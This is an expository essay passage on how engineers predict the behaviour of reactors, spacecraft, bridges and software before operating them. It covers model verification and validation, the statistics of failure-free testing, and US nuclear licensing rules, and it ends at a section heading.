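# Predicting how a new high-stakes system will behave before it is operated

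## Predicted operation and discovery by trial

Engineers who build nuclear reactors, spacecraft and other systems whose failure would be unacceptable try to predict what a new system will do before anyone runs it. They build a model of the system, test the model against experiments, and use it to calculate how the system should behave. They start operating the system only after they have this prediction, then bring it into service gradually and check each result against what they predicted. Predicted operation is a convenient name for this approach.

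Discovery by trial is the older way to learn how a machine behaves. People build the machine with the best knowledge they have, operate it, and correct the design after each failure or surprise. Aviation engineers call their version "fly-fix-fly". *History of System Safety* (2018) describes how they designed an aircraft as well as they could, flew it until it crashed, fixed it and flew it again.

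### One footbridge, two methods

Suppose a town wants a steel footbridge 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, strong enough for a dense crowd that weighs about a tonne on every metre of its length. One team of engineers calculates before it builds. For a beam that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load, a standard formula gives the sag at the middle:

sag = 5wL⁴ / 384EI

The letter w stands for the load on each metre, L for the span, E for the stiffness of the steel, and I for how well the shape of the girders resists bending. For the team's girders, the formula gives a sag of 40 mm under the full crowd. Sag rises in proportion to load, so the formula also gives 10 mm under a quarter of that load, 20 mm under half and 30 mm under three quarters. The team writes these figures down and decides to accept no more than 80 mm of sag. Then it lays sandbags on the deck, a quarter of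 the full load at a time, and measures the sag.

Under the first quarter the bridge sags 10 mm. Under half the load it sags 27 mm.

The bridge would have passed a test of whether it stands, since nothing has broken and the 27 mm sag is far below 80 mm. The team still takes the sandbags off, because the sag should have doubled according to the formula and it nearly tripled. Something the formula leaves out is affecting the bridge. Perhaps a bolted joint is slipping, or a support is sinking into the bank. Until the engineers find the cause, they have no grounds for any figure at full load, including the 54 mm they would get by doubling 27.

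A second team builds a bridge by eye, based on bridges it has seen elsewhere, and opens it to the public. The bridge collapses under the first festival crowd. The team fits thicker girders, and the new bridge lasts two years before a flood undermines one end. The team digs deeper foundations, and the third bridge is still standing. The team has learned from these failures, and its third bridge may be a good one. But it lost a bridge to learn each lesson, and it knows only that the present bridge has held every crowd so far, because it has not calculated whether the bridge would hold a bigger one.

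Both teams experimented, but only the first predicted a number before each experiment. The result could therefore contradict the prediction, and a bridge that stood but sagged by the wrong amount counted as a warning. The second team had no prediction to compare its results with, so it could learn only from the outcome itself. Comparing a measurement with a prediction can reveal a fault well before the fault does damage. That is why the physicists who started the first nuclear reactor in 1942 checked its response at each stage against a forecast, and why Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, stresses in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that a good test yields many measurements to compare with the model, not just a pass or a fail.

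Bridge engineers use both kinds of test. In a diagnostic load test, they put a moderate load on the bridge, compare the measured response with the calculated one, and revise the calculation if the two disagree. In a proof load test, they apply a much heavier load to show that the bridge can carry it. They watch their instruments throughout and stop if the readings pass a limit, but the load itself is dangerous. Standards for Highways' *CS 463* (2019), the British standard for load-testing bridges, describes collapse as an unavoidable risk in a proving test and one that engineers cannot entirely discount in the milder supplementary tests.

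Discovery by trial can work well. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2003) gives it part of the credit for the safety of commercial aircraft, whose designs change so little that the lessons of past crashes still apply. When manufacturers introduced new technology, such as computerised flight controls and screen-based cockpits, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of mistakes.

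The American ballistic missile programmes of the 1950s and early 1960s had no settled design to learn from. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet entering service, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos during operational tests. According to an Air Force manual quoted by Leveson on one silo accident, the designers had planned the counterweights of the silo's lift only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it. They had not considered that after an exercise the crew would need to lower the missile, still full of fuel, to drain it. On the first attempt, the drive held until the last five feet, then the missile dropped, leaving a hole about 100 feet across where the 40-foot-wide silo had been. The Department of Defense came to regard the fly-fix-fly approach as too costly for missiles and unacceptable for nuclear weapons.

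A model alone would not have saved that silo. The designers could presumably have calculated the loads during emptying as well as filling, but they had not thought to. A model predicts only the quantities that somebody thinks to calculate, and much of the field's vocabulary exists to make people specify those quantities.

### The vocabulary

The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a committee report on computer simulation in physics and engineering, defines a model as a representation of some portion of the world in a form that people can readily manipulate. Most of the field would recognise the report's definitions, though usage varies. The sag formula is a model in this sense, but a model of a reactor or a spacecraft is more often a large set of differential equations that a computer can solve only approximately.

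A quantity of interest is a numerical characteristic of the system that matters to someone, typically because it informs a decision. For the footbridge it is the sag at the middle under full load, and for a reactor it might be the highest fuel temperature. The National Research Council committee holds that a statement about a model's error has a sound basis only when it refers to a named quantity of interest. A simulation may predict the average stress in a component quite accurately but the maximum stress badly, so no single error figure covers both. If the component will crack where the stress is highest, an accurate average is little help in predicting whether it will crack.

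Verification is checking that the computer solves the model's equations correctly. In code verification, programmers run the program on problems with known answers to check that it carries out the intended calculation. In solution verification, analysts estimate the numerical error in the particular quantity of interest, because the error can differ from one quantity to another within a single run. Both checks are mathematical and don't test whether the equations describe the real system, so a program could solve the sag formula to ten decimal places and still fail to predict that the bridge will sink into the mud.

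In validation, engineers compare the model's output with experimental measurements to judge whether the model represents reality well enough for a stated use. The difference they measure may be tolerable for one purpose and far too large for another.

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters to fit data. Engineers often have to infer parameters from experiments because neither theory nor earlier measurement supplies them. Suppose the footbridge team had lowered the stiffness E in its formula until the formula gave the measured sag of 27 mm at half load. That match would be no evidence for the formula, since the team had forced it. A measurement the team had not used could still expose the problem. The adjusted formula gives 13.5 mm at quarter load, where the bridge sagged 10 mm. For this reason the National Research Council committee recommends holdout tests, in which analysts set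 some of the data aside, predict it, and only then compare.

The committee illustrates these terms with the example of predicting how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres when the only tower available is 60 metres high. The model includes only gravity, so the time to fall from a height h is the square root of 2h/g. For the exercise, the committee treats g, the acceleration due to gravity, as unknown but between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. The predicted time for 100 metres is therefore between about 4.1 and 5.0 seconds.

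1. To calibrate the model, the experimenters drop the ball from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, with a timing error of about a tenth of a second, and use the times to narrow the range of g.
2. To validate it, they predict the time for a 60-metre drop and then make the drop. The measured time agrees well with the prediction. It counts as a test because it played no part in fixing g.
3. To answer the original question, they use the model for 100 metres, a height from which nobody has dropped anything.

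The validation domain is the range of conditions in which experiments have tested the model, in this case bowling balls falling from heights of up to 60 metres. Extrapolation means using a model for conditions or quantities outside that domain, as in the 100-metre prediction. The calculated uncertainty for 100 metres includes the timing error and the remaining uncertainty about g, but not the effects of anything the model omits. The National Research Council committee concedes that even in this simple case, it is hard to say formally how much confidence the 100-metre prediction deserves.

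The model omits air resistance, which matters little for a ball as heavy as a bowling ball at these speeds. When the committee applied the gravity-only model, calibrated on the bowling ball, to a basketball and a baseball, the model did not predict their fall times accurately. The experimenters could not have foreseen this from the bowling-ball data, because the model had succeeded in every comparison and the effect of air resistance had always been too small to notice.

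Some forecasters can do without this sort of reasoning because they have a long record of hits and misses. The National Research Council committee compares two ways of predicting the next day's high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. If the forecaster simply repeats today's high, the forecast is within 14 degrees Fahrenheit of the actual high nine times in ten. The National Weather Service's forecast is within 6 degrees equally often. Anyone can work out these error bands from past forecasts and temperatures without knowing how the weather service's models operate. The builders of the first system of its kind have no such record, so their confidence has to come from understanding the system and from experiments on things that resemble it.

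### Valid for what?

The National Research Council committee found that nobody can justify calling a model "validated" without qualification. A proper statement names the quantity of interest, the accuracy, and the conditions for which the claim holds. If the footbridge test had gone well, the team might have said that its formula gives the sag at mid-span to within 2 mm for people standing still, up to the full design load. That claim would not cover a crowd walking in rhythm, which can set a bridge swaying, because the formula does not include time and so cannot represent swaying.

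In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) argue that validity is a property of a prediction, and that it makes no sense to speak of the validity of a model in general. The same model may yield valid predictions of some quantities in some circumstances and poor predictions of others. They contrast this with the way scientists judge theories, where any conflict with observation counts against the theory. By that standard Newtonian mechanics is false, and relativity has replaced it. Engineers still use it every day, and their predictions are valid as long as its faults do not significantly affect the quantity they are predicting.

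For a person crossing a footbridge, the relativistic correction to Newton's laws is about one part in a hundred million billion, far smaller than the variation in the steel from one girder to the next. For a navigation satellite, whether Newton's laws are accurate enough depends on the quantity being predicted. They predict well enough when the satellite will rise above the horizon. But relativity makes the satellite's clock gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks at ground level, and light travels more than 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds. A navigation system that relied on Newton's laws for the clock rate would soon be useless.

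An engineer who wants to rely on a false model therefore needs some reason to think its faults are harmless for the purpose at hand. A close fit to existing data is not such a reason. Oliver and colleagues point out that it shows only that the model can predict the observed quantities under the observed conditions, whereas decisions usually depend on a quantity that nobody has yet been able to observe.

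The National Research Council committee prefers to estimate how wrong a model is for the quantity in question, and then to ask whether the decision can tolerate an error of that size. It finds fault with two alternatives. One is to treat the best available model as if it were reality because nobody can do better at present. Someone who has to decide at once whether to evacuate a coast ahead of a possible tsunami may have no other choice, but this approach leaves the size of the error unexamined. The other is to refuse to use any model until someone has proved it accurate. This can lead people to do nothing when they ought to act, even though it sounds rigorous. Nobody is likely to prove a climate model accurate in every detail soon, and ignoring the predictions of such models could do harm.

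### The steps of predicted operation

Industries differ in the details, but the work falls into a rough order.

1. Decide whether prediction has to come first. Where failures are cheap and people can recover from them, trial may be the quicker teacher.
2. Build the model and test it against experiments, usually starting with simple components and working up towards the whole system.
3. Predict the quantity of interest under the conditions of real operation, which for a new system often lie outside the validation domain.
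4. Turn the prediction into a margin, the distance between the predicted value and the value at which the system becomes unsafe.
5. Allow for the chance that the analysis is wrong, whether through a phenomenon that nobody included or a plain mistake.
6. Start the system in steps, with a predicted result for each, and stop when a measurement disagrees. A wrong number at this stage sends the engineers back to the model, even if the system seems to be running perfectly well.

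## Deciding whether prediction must come first

A baker who wants to know whether a new oven browns bread evenly bakes a loaf. Nobody models the oven first, and nobody should. If the loaf burns, the baker loses some flour, sees the black crust at once, turns down the heat and tries again in the same kitchen. Trial serves the baker well because four conditions hold:

- People can survive the failure and recover from it.
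- The failure shows itself while there is still time to act.
- The failure teaches something that improves the next attempt.
- The conditions of the trial match the conditions of use.

Trial is a poor guide when any of these is missing. The Atlas F crew learned what was wrong with the lift after dropping a fuelled missile, which destroyed the silo. Neutron bombardment makes a reactor vessel's steel brittle over decades, so a vessel that will crack in its thirtieth year may show no flaws during its first.

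*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that software often lacks the last two conditions. A programmer who repairs one fault can introduce another, and in some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. A program that runs well at one site may fail often at another where people use it differently. Test results indicate how reliable a program will be in real use only if the test inputs resemble those it will receive there.

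Engineers can sometimes supply a missing condition, for example by clearing people away from a test or fitting instruments that detect damage early. If they can't, they have to predict how the system will behave before operating it.

### The case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that modern societies try to prevent harm in advance far too often. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he compared anticipation, which means working out dangers beforehand and preventing them, with resilience, which means keeping the ability to recover from whatever goes wrong and learning from it. He held that resilience is usually better and that people acquire it by trial and error. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, describes this process as decentralised, with many people and firms experimenting, failing in small ways and adapting. Some AI developers justify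 releasing their models in stages in roughly the same way.

Wildavsky argued that planners can prevent only the dangers somebody has thought of, while a general ability to cope also helps with the others. He also considered the cost of precautions. CEI's *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary by a think tank that campaigns against regulation, argues that richer people eat better, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often, so a precaution that makes people poorer also does some harm to their health. Wildavsky concluded that a safety rule should at least save more people than it kills.

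He also borrowed from the ecologist C. S. Holling, who had found that populations in harsh, changeable climates absorb shocks better than populations in mild ones. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because ecologists can study only the populations that survived their shocks, and because a population can recover well even after most of its members have died.

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Within days Wildavsky wrote a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), arguing that the accident did not refute him because accidents only confirm that risk is part of life. The industry learned a great deal from the accident, notably about training operators. But it could do so with tolerable harm only because the designers had anticipated a serious accident and included a containment building, which kept in nearly all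 the radioactive material.

Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. His case for trial therefore depends on errors staying small and separate. It is strong for consumer products and most businesses, but much weaker for a reactor or a crewed spacecraft.

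### Rockets with and without a crew

SpaceX has used both methods. Its Starship, a rocket about 120 metres tall, first flew as a complete vehicle in April 2023. Elon Musk, who runs the company, had put the chance of success at about even. Several of the 33 booster engines failed, the two stages did not separate, and the rocket tumbled until it broke up about four minutes after lift-off. On the second flight, that November, all 33 engines burned and the stages separated, but SpaceX lost both stages soon afterwards. On the third flight, the upper stage reached space and broke up on the way down. On the fourth, in June 2024, both stages made controlled landings in the sea.

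These early flights came close to meeting all four conditions. Nobody was aboard, and the route was over water. Cameras and sensors recorded each failure, SpaceX was already building the next vehicles, and no ground test could have matched a real flight.

SpaceX still needed a prediction before it could launch Starship. The US Federal Aviation Administration licenses a launch only if calculations show that the expected number of public casualties is at most 0.0001. Those calculations depend on the rocket breaking up promptly when its destruct charges fire, but on the first flight it held together for about 40 seconds afterward. The exhaust also tore up the concrete under the launch pad and scattered dust over a town several miles away. SpaceX had expected the concrete to last for one launch, based on a test firing at about half thrust. Nobody was hurt, but the judgment that a failure would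 be survivable was itself a prediction, and it relied on assumptions that turned out to be wrong.

NASA required that Crew Dragon, the capsule that carries astronauts to the International Space Station, have no more than a 1 in 270 chance of losing its crew per mission. SpaceX flew a capsule to the station without a crew in March 2019. The next month, the same capsule exploded on a test stand just before engineers were to fire its escape engines. A leaking valve had let liquid oxidiser into a helium line, and when the system was pressurised, the liquid struck a titanium valve and ignited it. SpaceX redesigned that part of the system, tested the escape engines in flight in January 2020, and launched two astronauts that May.

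Testing revealed the faulty valve while nobody was in the capsule. But one successful trip to the station and one escape test could not have established a risk as low as 1 in 270. NASA had to get that figure from analysis because it could not feasibly fly enough tests.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has a fixed chance p of failing in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the p at which such a record would occur only one time in twenty:

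(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the tester can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 100, because a system with a higher rate would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. Supporting Crew Dragon's figure of 1 in 270 this way would take about 810 missions without the loss of a crew. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need more trials to support the same claim.

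Civil aviation sets a much harder target, usually less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation for each of an airliner's critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that suggests this target is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that only just meets it has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

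To support that claim by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. One unit running day and night would take about 340,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand units would take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to see a flight-control computer fail in testing. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours on average. At that rate, testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

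Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way of trying to predict the reliability of a program's final version without testing it to the end. Programmers test the program until it fails, fix the bug, test again, and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. Butler and Finelli extended its curve to the rate that a flight-control computer would need, a few failures in a million billion inputs. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

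Testing faster than real time helps with some systems. If a program handles only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 months by Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, which is feasible. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers have no idle time to skip.

Bugs differ greatly in how often they cause a failure, and testers naturally find the frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini show this with records from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

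Littlewood and Strigini then ask what an observer with no prior view of the failure rate should conclude from a clean record. If the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, then, the observer should give even odds that the system will last another 1,000. Anyone who needs a median life of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe, before the test begins, that the system will reach the million. Other evidence has to justify that belief. In older branches of engineering, that evidence can come from well-understood theory, designs that change gradually, and parts built much stronger than necessary. Littlewood and Strigini found less evidence of this kind for software, where a tiny change in input can produce a completely different output and there is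 often no measurable stress against which to leave a margin.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and stood by it. Cheap, fast computers had by then made enormous simulated test runs possible. But engineers who rely on such runs need to trust both the simulator and whatever decides which outputs count as correct, because a flaw in either could invalidate a billion hours of results.

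The same arithmetic applies to automated cars, though the target is less extreme. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Any fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so they also calculated that measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with a good chance of proving it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Testing is far more useful for injuries because they are more common. The fleet could show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human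 drivers by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor asked why anyone would use only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, the 400 years would fall to 14. The arithmetic is right, but 100,000 cars on public roads are a product in use, and the public would be taking part in the trial. Such a fleet can eventually show how safe the cars are, but not in time to inform the decision to release them.

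Designers can also build a system so that no single component has to be extraordinarily reliable. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines told analysts never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that failure rate with about 30,000 failure-free trials, and separate backup systems provide the rest of the reliability the plant needs. But in 2011 they noted that plans for a new British reactor called for a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands.

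### The American rule for novel reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, has written the choice between prediction and trial into law. Paragraph (e) of *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications* (10 CFR 50.43) covers designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors licensed before 1997, as well as designs that achieve safety by new means, such as passive cooling that needs no pumps. Until late 2026, an applicant could satisfy paragraph (e) in two ways.

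The first route relies on analysis. The applicant must show by analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these that each safety feature works and that the features do not interfere with one another unacceptably. There must also be enough data to assess the analytical tools used in the safety analysis, covering a sufficient range of normal operation, transients (temporary disturbances such as a pump stopping) and specified accidents. The data must include the core in its equilibrium state, which it reaches only after several refuellings.

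On the second route, the applicant tests a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. The eCFR, the online federal code, defines a prototype plant as one used to test new safety features and similar to the first or standard plant "in all features and size". A small research reactor would not qualify, so the rule keeps the trial fairly close to real use. The prototype may carry extra safety features, and the NRC may impose additional requirements on its site, equipment and operation. These precautions are meant to make a failure during the tests survivable by protecting the public and the staff from accidents.

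A prototype cannot establish a very low accident rate by running without an accident. The NRC's long-standing benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one event in 10,000 years of operation, and by the 3/n rule a single prototype would have to run for 30,000 years without such damage to demonstrate it. In a few years, though, the prototype can provide measurements of how the whole plant behaves, which engineers can compare with their calculations.

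In 2026 the NRC added a third route alongside the two older ones. President Trump had ordered it in May 2025 to speed up approval of designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) had already tested, and not to revisit risks those departments had dealt with. In April the NRC (2026) proposed letting applicants use information from a reactor that either department had authorised, such as one of the 2026 pilot reactors, if the design "has been tested and has demonstrated the ability to function safely". The commission completed the rule in October, and it takes effect 30 days after publication. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

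Camacho (2025) reported in *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* that some scientists and former regulators warned of a danger to public health when the NRC agreed that year to rely on the Department of Energy's reviews. The wording of the April proposal partly supports their concern. Both older routes require data or tests over a sufficient range of conditions, including accidents. The proposed paragraph for the third route did not repeat that phrase, although the matching change to Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, did require applicants to consider the range of conditions that the safety features must handle throughout the plant's life. A few months of trouble-free operation gives a demonstration reactor only a very short record. That record is much better evidence if the operators predicted the temperatures and pressures beforehand and the applicant can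 show how accurate the predictions were.

The commission proposed a far broader overhaul in July 2026. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* lists the major provisions. One would let plant owners change their safety analysis methods without prior NRC approval in cases that now require it, if they adopt an acceptable programme for verifying and validating their models and estimating the uncertainty in the results. The list does not include a change to the prototype rule.

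## Building the model and testing it against experiments

Verifying and validating a model starts with deciding what the model has to predict. In *V&V Framework*, a guide from Sandia National Laboratories, Hills, Maniaci and Naughton (2015) advise the team to write down the quantity to be predicted, the scenario, and how heavily the final decision will depend on the prediction.

Hills and colleagues give the example of a storage tank that has to survive a jet fuel fire. Engineers will test one tank in the fire that simulations suggest would be hardest on it, and rely on the model for other fuels and winds. Hills and colleagues have the model predict when the metal first deforms permanently, rather than the more obvious quantity, whether the tank will breach. "Breach" could mean the first crack, a crack more than an inch long, or a hole big enough to release the pressure within a certain time,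 and a model may not predict any of these accurately. It may do much better at predicting permanent deformation. Engineers can then use the model to identify fires in which the tank is safe, but not to estimate how much fiercer a fire would have to be to burst it.

The right quantity also depends on the scenario. In the 2000s the US Department of Energy was planning the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a reactor with a graphite core and helium coolant. If the machines that circulate the helium stop while the gas is still under pressure, natural convection carries heat upward. According to the NRC's *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)*, the main concern is then the top of the reactor vessel, and the fuel stays well within its limits. If the helium escapes, little gas remains to carry the heat away, and the fuel gets hotter for about two days. Accurate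 predictions of fuel temperature may therefore be of little help in the first accident but essential in the second.

### Ranking the physics

A team cannot model every process in a reactor accident equally well, so it has to decide which ones to prioritize. The nuclear industry developed the phenomena identification and ranking table for this purpose in the 1980s. A panel of experts lists the physical phenomena that could affect the quantity of interest in each scenario, then rates each one high, medium or low for importance and for how well it is understood. The experts first rate the phenomena individually, then discuss their reasons and agree on a rating.

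The NRC convened five such panels for the helium-cooled reactor, with between three and eleven members each. The panel on accidents and heat flow produced these ratings, among many others:

| Phenomenon | Situation | Importance | Knowledge | Some of the panel's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium that bypasses the fuel channels | Normal operation | High | Low | The flow changes as gaps between the graphite blocks shift, and operators can't measure it directly |
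| Mixing of hot gas streams as they leave the core | Normal operation | High | Low | The turbulence is very complex, and hot spots caused failures in an earlier reactor |
| Conduction of heat through the core | Loss of helium pressure | High | Medium | It strongly affects the peak fuel temperature, and experts disagree about which model is best |
| Heat from radioactive decay after shutdown | Loss of forced cooling | High | Medium | Its distribution is hard to calculate in a ring-shaped core |
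| Oxidation of the graphite that supports the core | Air leaking in | High | Medium | Chemists understand the reaction well, but the conditions around the graphite are hard to calculate |

All five have high importance because the NRC's summary lists only the phenomena that matter most and that experts do not fully understand. New experiments are most valuable for these phenomena. If a phenomenon hardly affects the result, a crude model of it is usually good enough.

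Hills and colleagues use a more detailed table, which scores each phenomenon separately on whether the physics in the model is adequate, whether the code implements it correctly, and whether experiments have tested it. A highly important phenomenon should score high on all three. The team marks a score in yellow if it is one step short and in red if it is two steps short. If nobody knows how important a phenomenon is, the team can vary it in the model and see how much the quantity of interest changes.

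These tables record expert opinion, and the experts do not always mean the same thing by a rating. Some members of the NRC's accident panel rated knowledge by how much people knew about a phenomenon. Others rated it by whether anyone needed to know more, so a poorly understood but harmless effect could score low with one expert and high with another. Any phenomenon that nobody listed also goes unranked.

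### Checking the computer's answer

After building a model, the team has to check that the computer solves the equations correctly. *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) uses the example of an imaginary wind tunnel in which air reaches eight times the speed of sound. The air cools as it expands through the nozzle. If it cools below 80 kelvin (about −193 °C), it can condense and damage the aircraft models under test. The quantity of interest is therefore the air temperature at the start of the test section.

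To calculate the temperature, the computer divides the nozzle into cells and solves an approximate version of the equations in each one. With Roy and Oberkampf's method, halving the width of the cells should cut the error to about a quarter. Their nozzle is simple enough that the equations have an exact solution, so they can run the program with smaller and smaller cells and check that the error shrinks at this rate. A program with a bug can give plausible temperatures, but its error will often shrink too slowly or settle at some value above zero.

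Most practical problems have no known exact solution, so programmers make one up. This is the method of manufactured solutions. Suppose a program calculates the temperature T along a rod that contains a heat source s, and that in suitable units the equation is

−d²T/dx² = s

The programmer picks a temperature curve, say T = sin x, and substitutes it into the equation to find the source that would produce it, which is also sin x. The programmer then gives the program this source and the matching temperatures at the ends of the rod, and checks whether it returns the original curve. No real rod needs to behave this way, because this tests only the program's mathematics.

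A correct program can still give an inaccurate answer if the grid is too coarse. To estimate this error, Roy and Oberkampf run the nozzle calculation on three grids, each with cells half as wide as the last:

| Number of cells | Calculated temperature |
|---|---|
| 128 | 85.307 K |
| 256 | 85.824 K |
| 512 | 85.954 K |

The first refinement raises the temperature by 0.517 K and the second by 0.130 K. If the error is proportional to the cell width raised to some power p, each halving of the cells should divide the change by 2ᵖ. The observed value of p is therefore

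p = log₂(0.517 / 0.130) = 1.99

Theory predicts 2 for this method, so the calculation is behaving as it should. The analysts can now estimate what would happen if they went on halving the cells forever. Each further change would be about a quarter of the one before, and together they would add up to

0.130 / (2ᵖ − 1) ≈ 0.044 K

Adding this to the result from the finest grid gives 85.998 K, the best estimate of the exact answer to the equations. This procedure is called Richardson extrapolation. The 128-cell grid's result differs from this estimate by about 0.69 K. Roy and Oberkampf multiply that difference by a safety factor of 1.25 and allow an error of 0.86 K either way. They accept the coarse grid because they need about a thousand runs to see how uncertain inputs affect the temperature.

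The estimate is reliable only if the grids are already fine enough for the error to shrink in this regular way, which Roy and Oberkampf warn is extremely difficult to achieve in complex simulations. A p of 0.6, for example, would have given the analysts reason to distrust both the grids and the extrapolation. Analysts also need to check for other numerical errors, such as those from rounding and from stopping the calculation before it has settled. Roy and Oberkampf add the limits on all these errors together, because a coarse grid gives the same wrong answer every time. Some analysts instead treat the errors as random, so that they partly cancel when combined.

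### Designing an experiment to test a model

The best estimate, 85.998 K, is within a few hundredths of a degree of the exact solution to the equations. It might still be several degrees from the temperature in a real tunnel, because the equations leave things out. Only an experiment can show the size of that error.

Many published experiments are poor tests of a model because the experimenters did not record everything the modellers need. In a wind tunnel, for example, friction slows the air next to the wall, which narrows the channel for the rest of the air. Roy and Oberkampf's tunnel has an effective radius of 14 cm if this layer of slow air is smooth and 13 cm if it is turbulent. If nobody has measured the layer, the modellers can only calculate a range of temperatures. That range might include the measured temperature just because it is wide, so a careless experiment can make a model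 look better than it is.

The sole purpose of a validation experiment is to find out how well a model predicts. In their encyclopedia article *Validation*, Roy and Oberkampf (2012) recommend that modellers and experimenters design the experiment together and run the simulation beforehand to plan it. The experimenters should measure every input the model requires and estimate the random and systematic errors in their measurements. They should measure local details as well as overall results, since a model can predict the total force on a wing correctly but place the pressure in the wrong spots. They should give the modellers all the inputs but withhold the results until the modellers have made their predictions.

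For the wind tunnel, Roy and Oberkampf imagine three validation experiments at pressures low enough for the layer of slow air to stay smooth. The low pressure removes the doubt about the radius and so gives a cleaner test of the rest of the model. But the real tunnel will run at a higher pressure, where the layer may be turbulent, so the team still has to predict how the tunnel will behave under conditions it has not tested.

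Hills and colleagues also want the team to decide before testing how it will use the results. In one example, engineers drive tapered spikes into a target at various speeds and compare the craters with the model's predictions. If the average crater area is within 30% of the prediction for every spike and speed, and the model gets the trends right, the engineers will use it to study other spike shapes at the same speeds while they design prototypes. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to accept a larger error afterwards.

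### From materials to the whole system

For a complex machine, engineers usually start with simple tests and work up to complicated ones. They first measure properties such as strength and conductivity in samples of material, across the expected range of temperatures. Then they test one physical effect at a time, such as radiant heat crossing a gap, and then several effects interacting. Finally, they test subsystems made from real hardware and, if possible, the complete system.

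Tests of material samples are fairly cheap, so engineers can repeat them many times and measure the results precisely. A test of the complete system includes interactions that no smaller test can reveal, but it may cost so much that the team can run it only once or twice, under a few conditions and with fewer instruments. Errors in the model can also cancel out in a test of the complete system. If a model overestimates both the heat entering a component and how fast the heat leaves, it may still predict the correct final temperature. Separate tests of heating and cooling would expose both errors.

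A small-scale experiment may not behave like the full-size system, because different effects change with size at different rates. A model reactor at one tenth of full size has a hundredth of the surface area but only a thousandth of the volume, so it loses heat much faster relative to the heat it holds. Nuclear engineers therefore have to work out which features of the small experiment will carry over to the full-size plant.

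Combining the results of the smaller tests is also hard. Engineers may measure temperature and heat flow in a component but need to know how long the whole system will last in a fire. Hills and colleagues mention several mathematical methods for carrying errors from one level to the next, but they decline to recommend any of them when the tests measured a different quantity from the one that matters, because nobody has established how robust the methods are. In practice, experts have to judge whether a discrepancy in a component threatens the prediction for the whole system.

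### Measuring the disagreement

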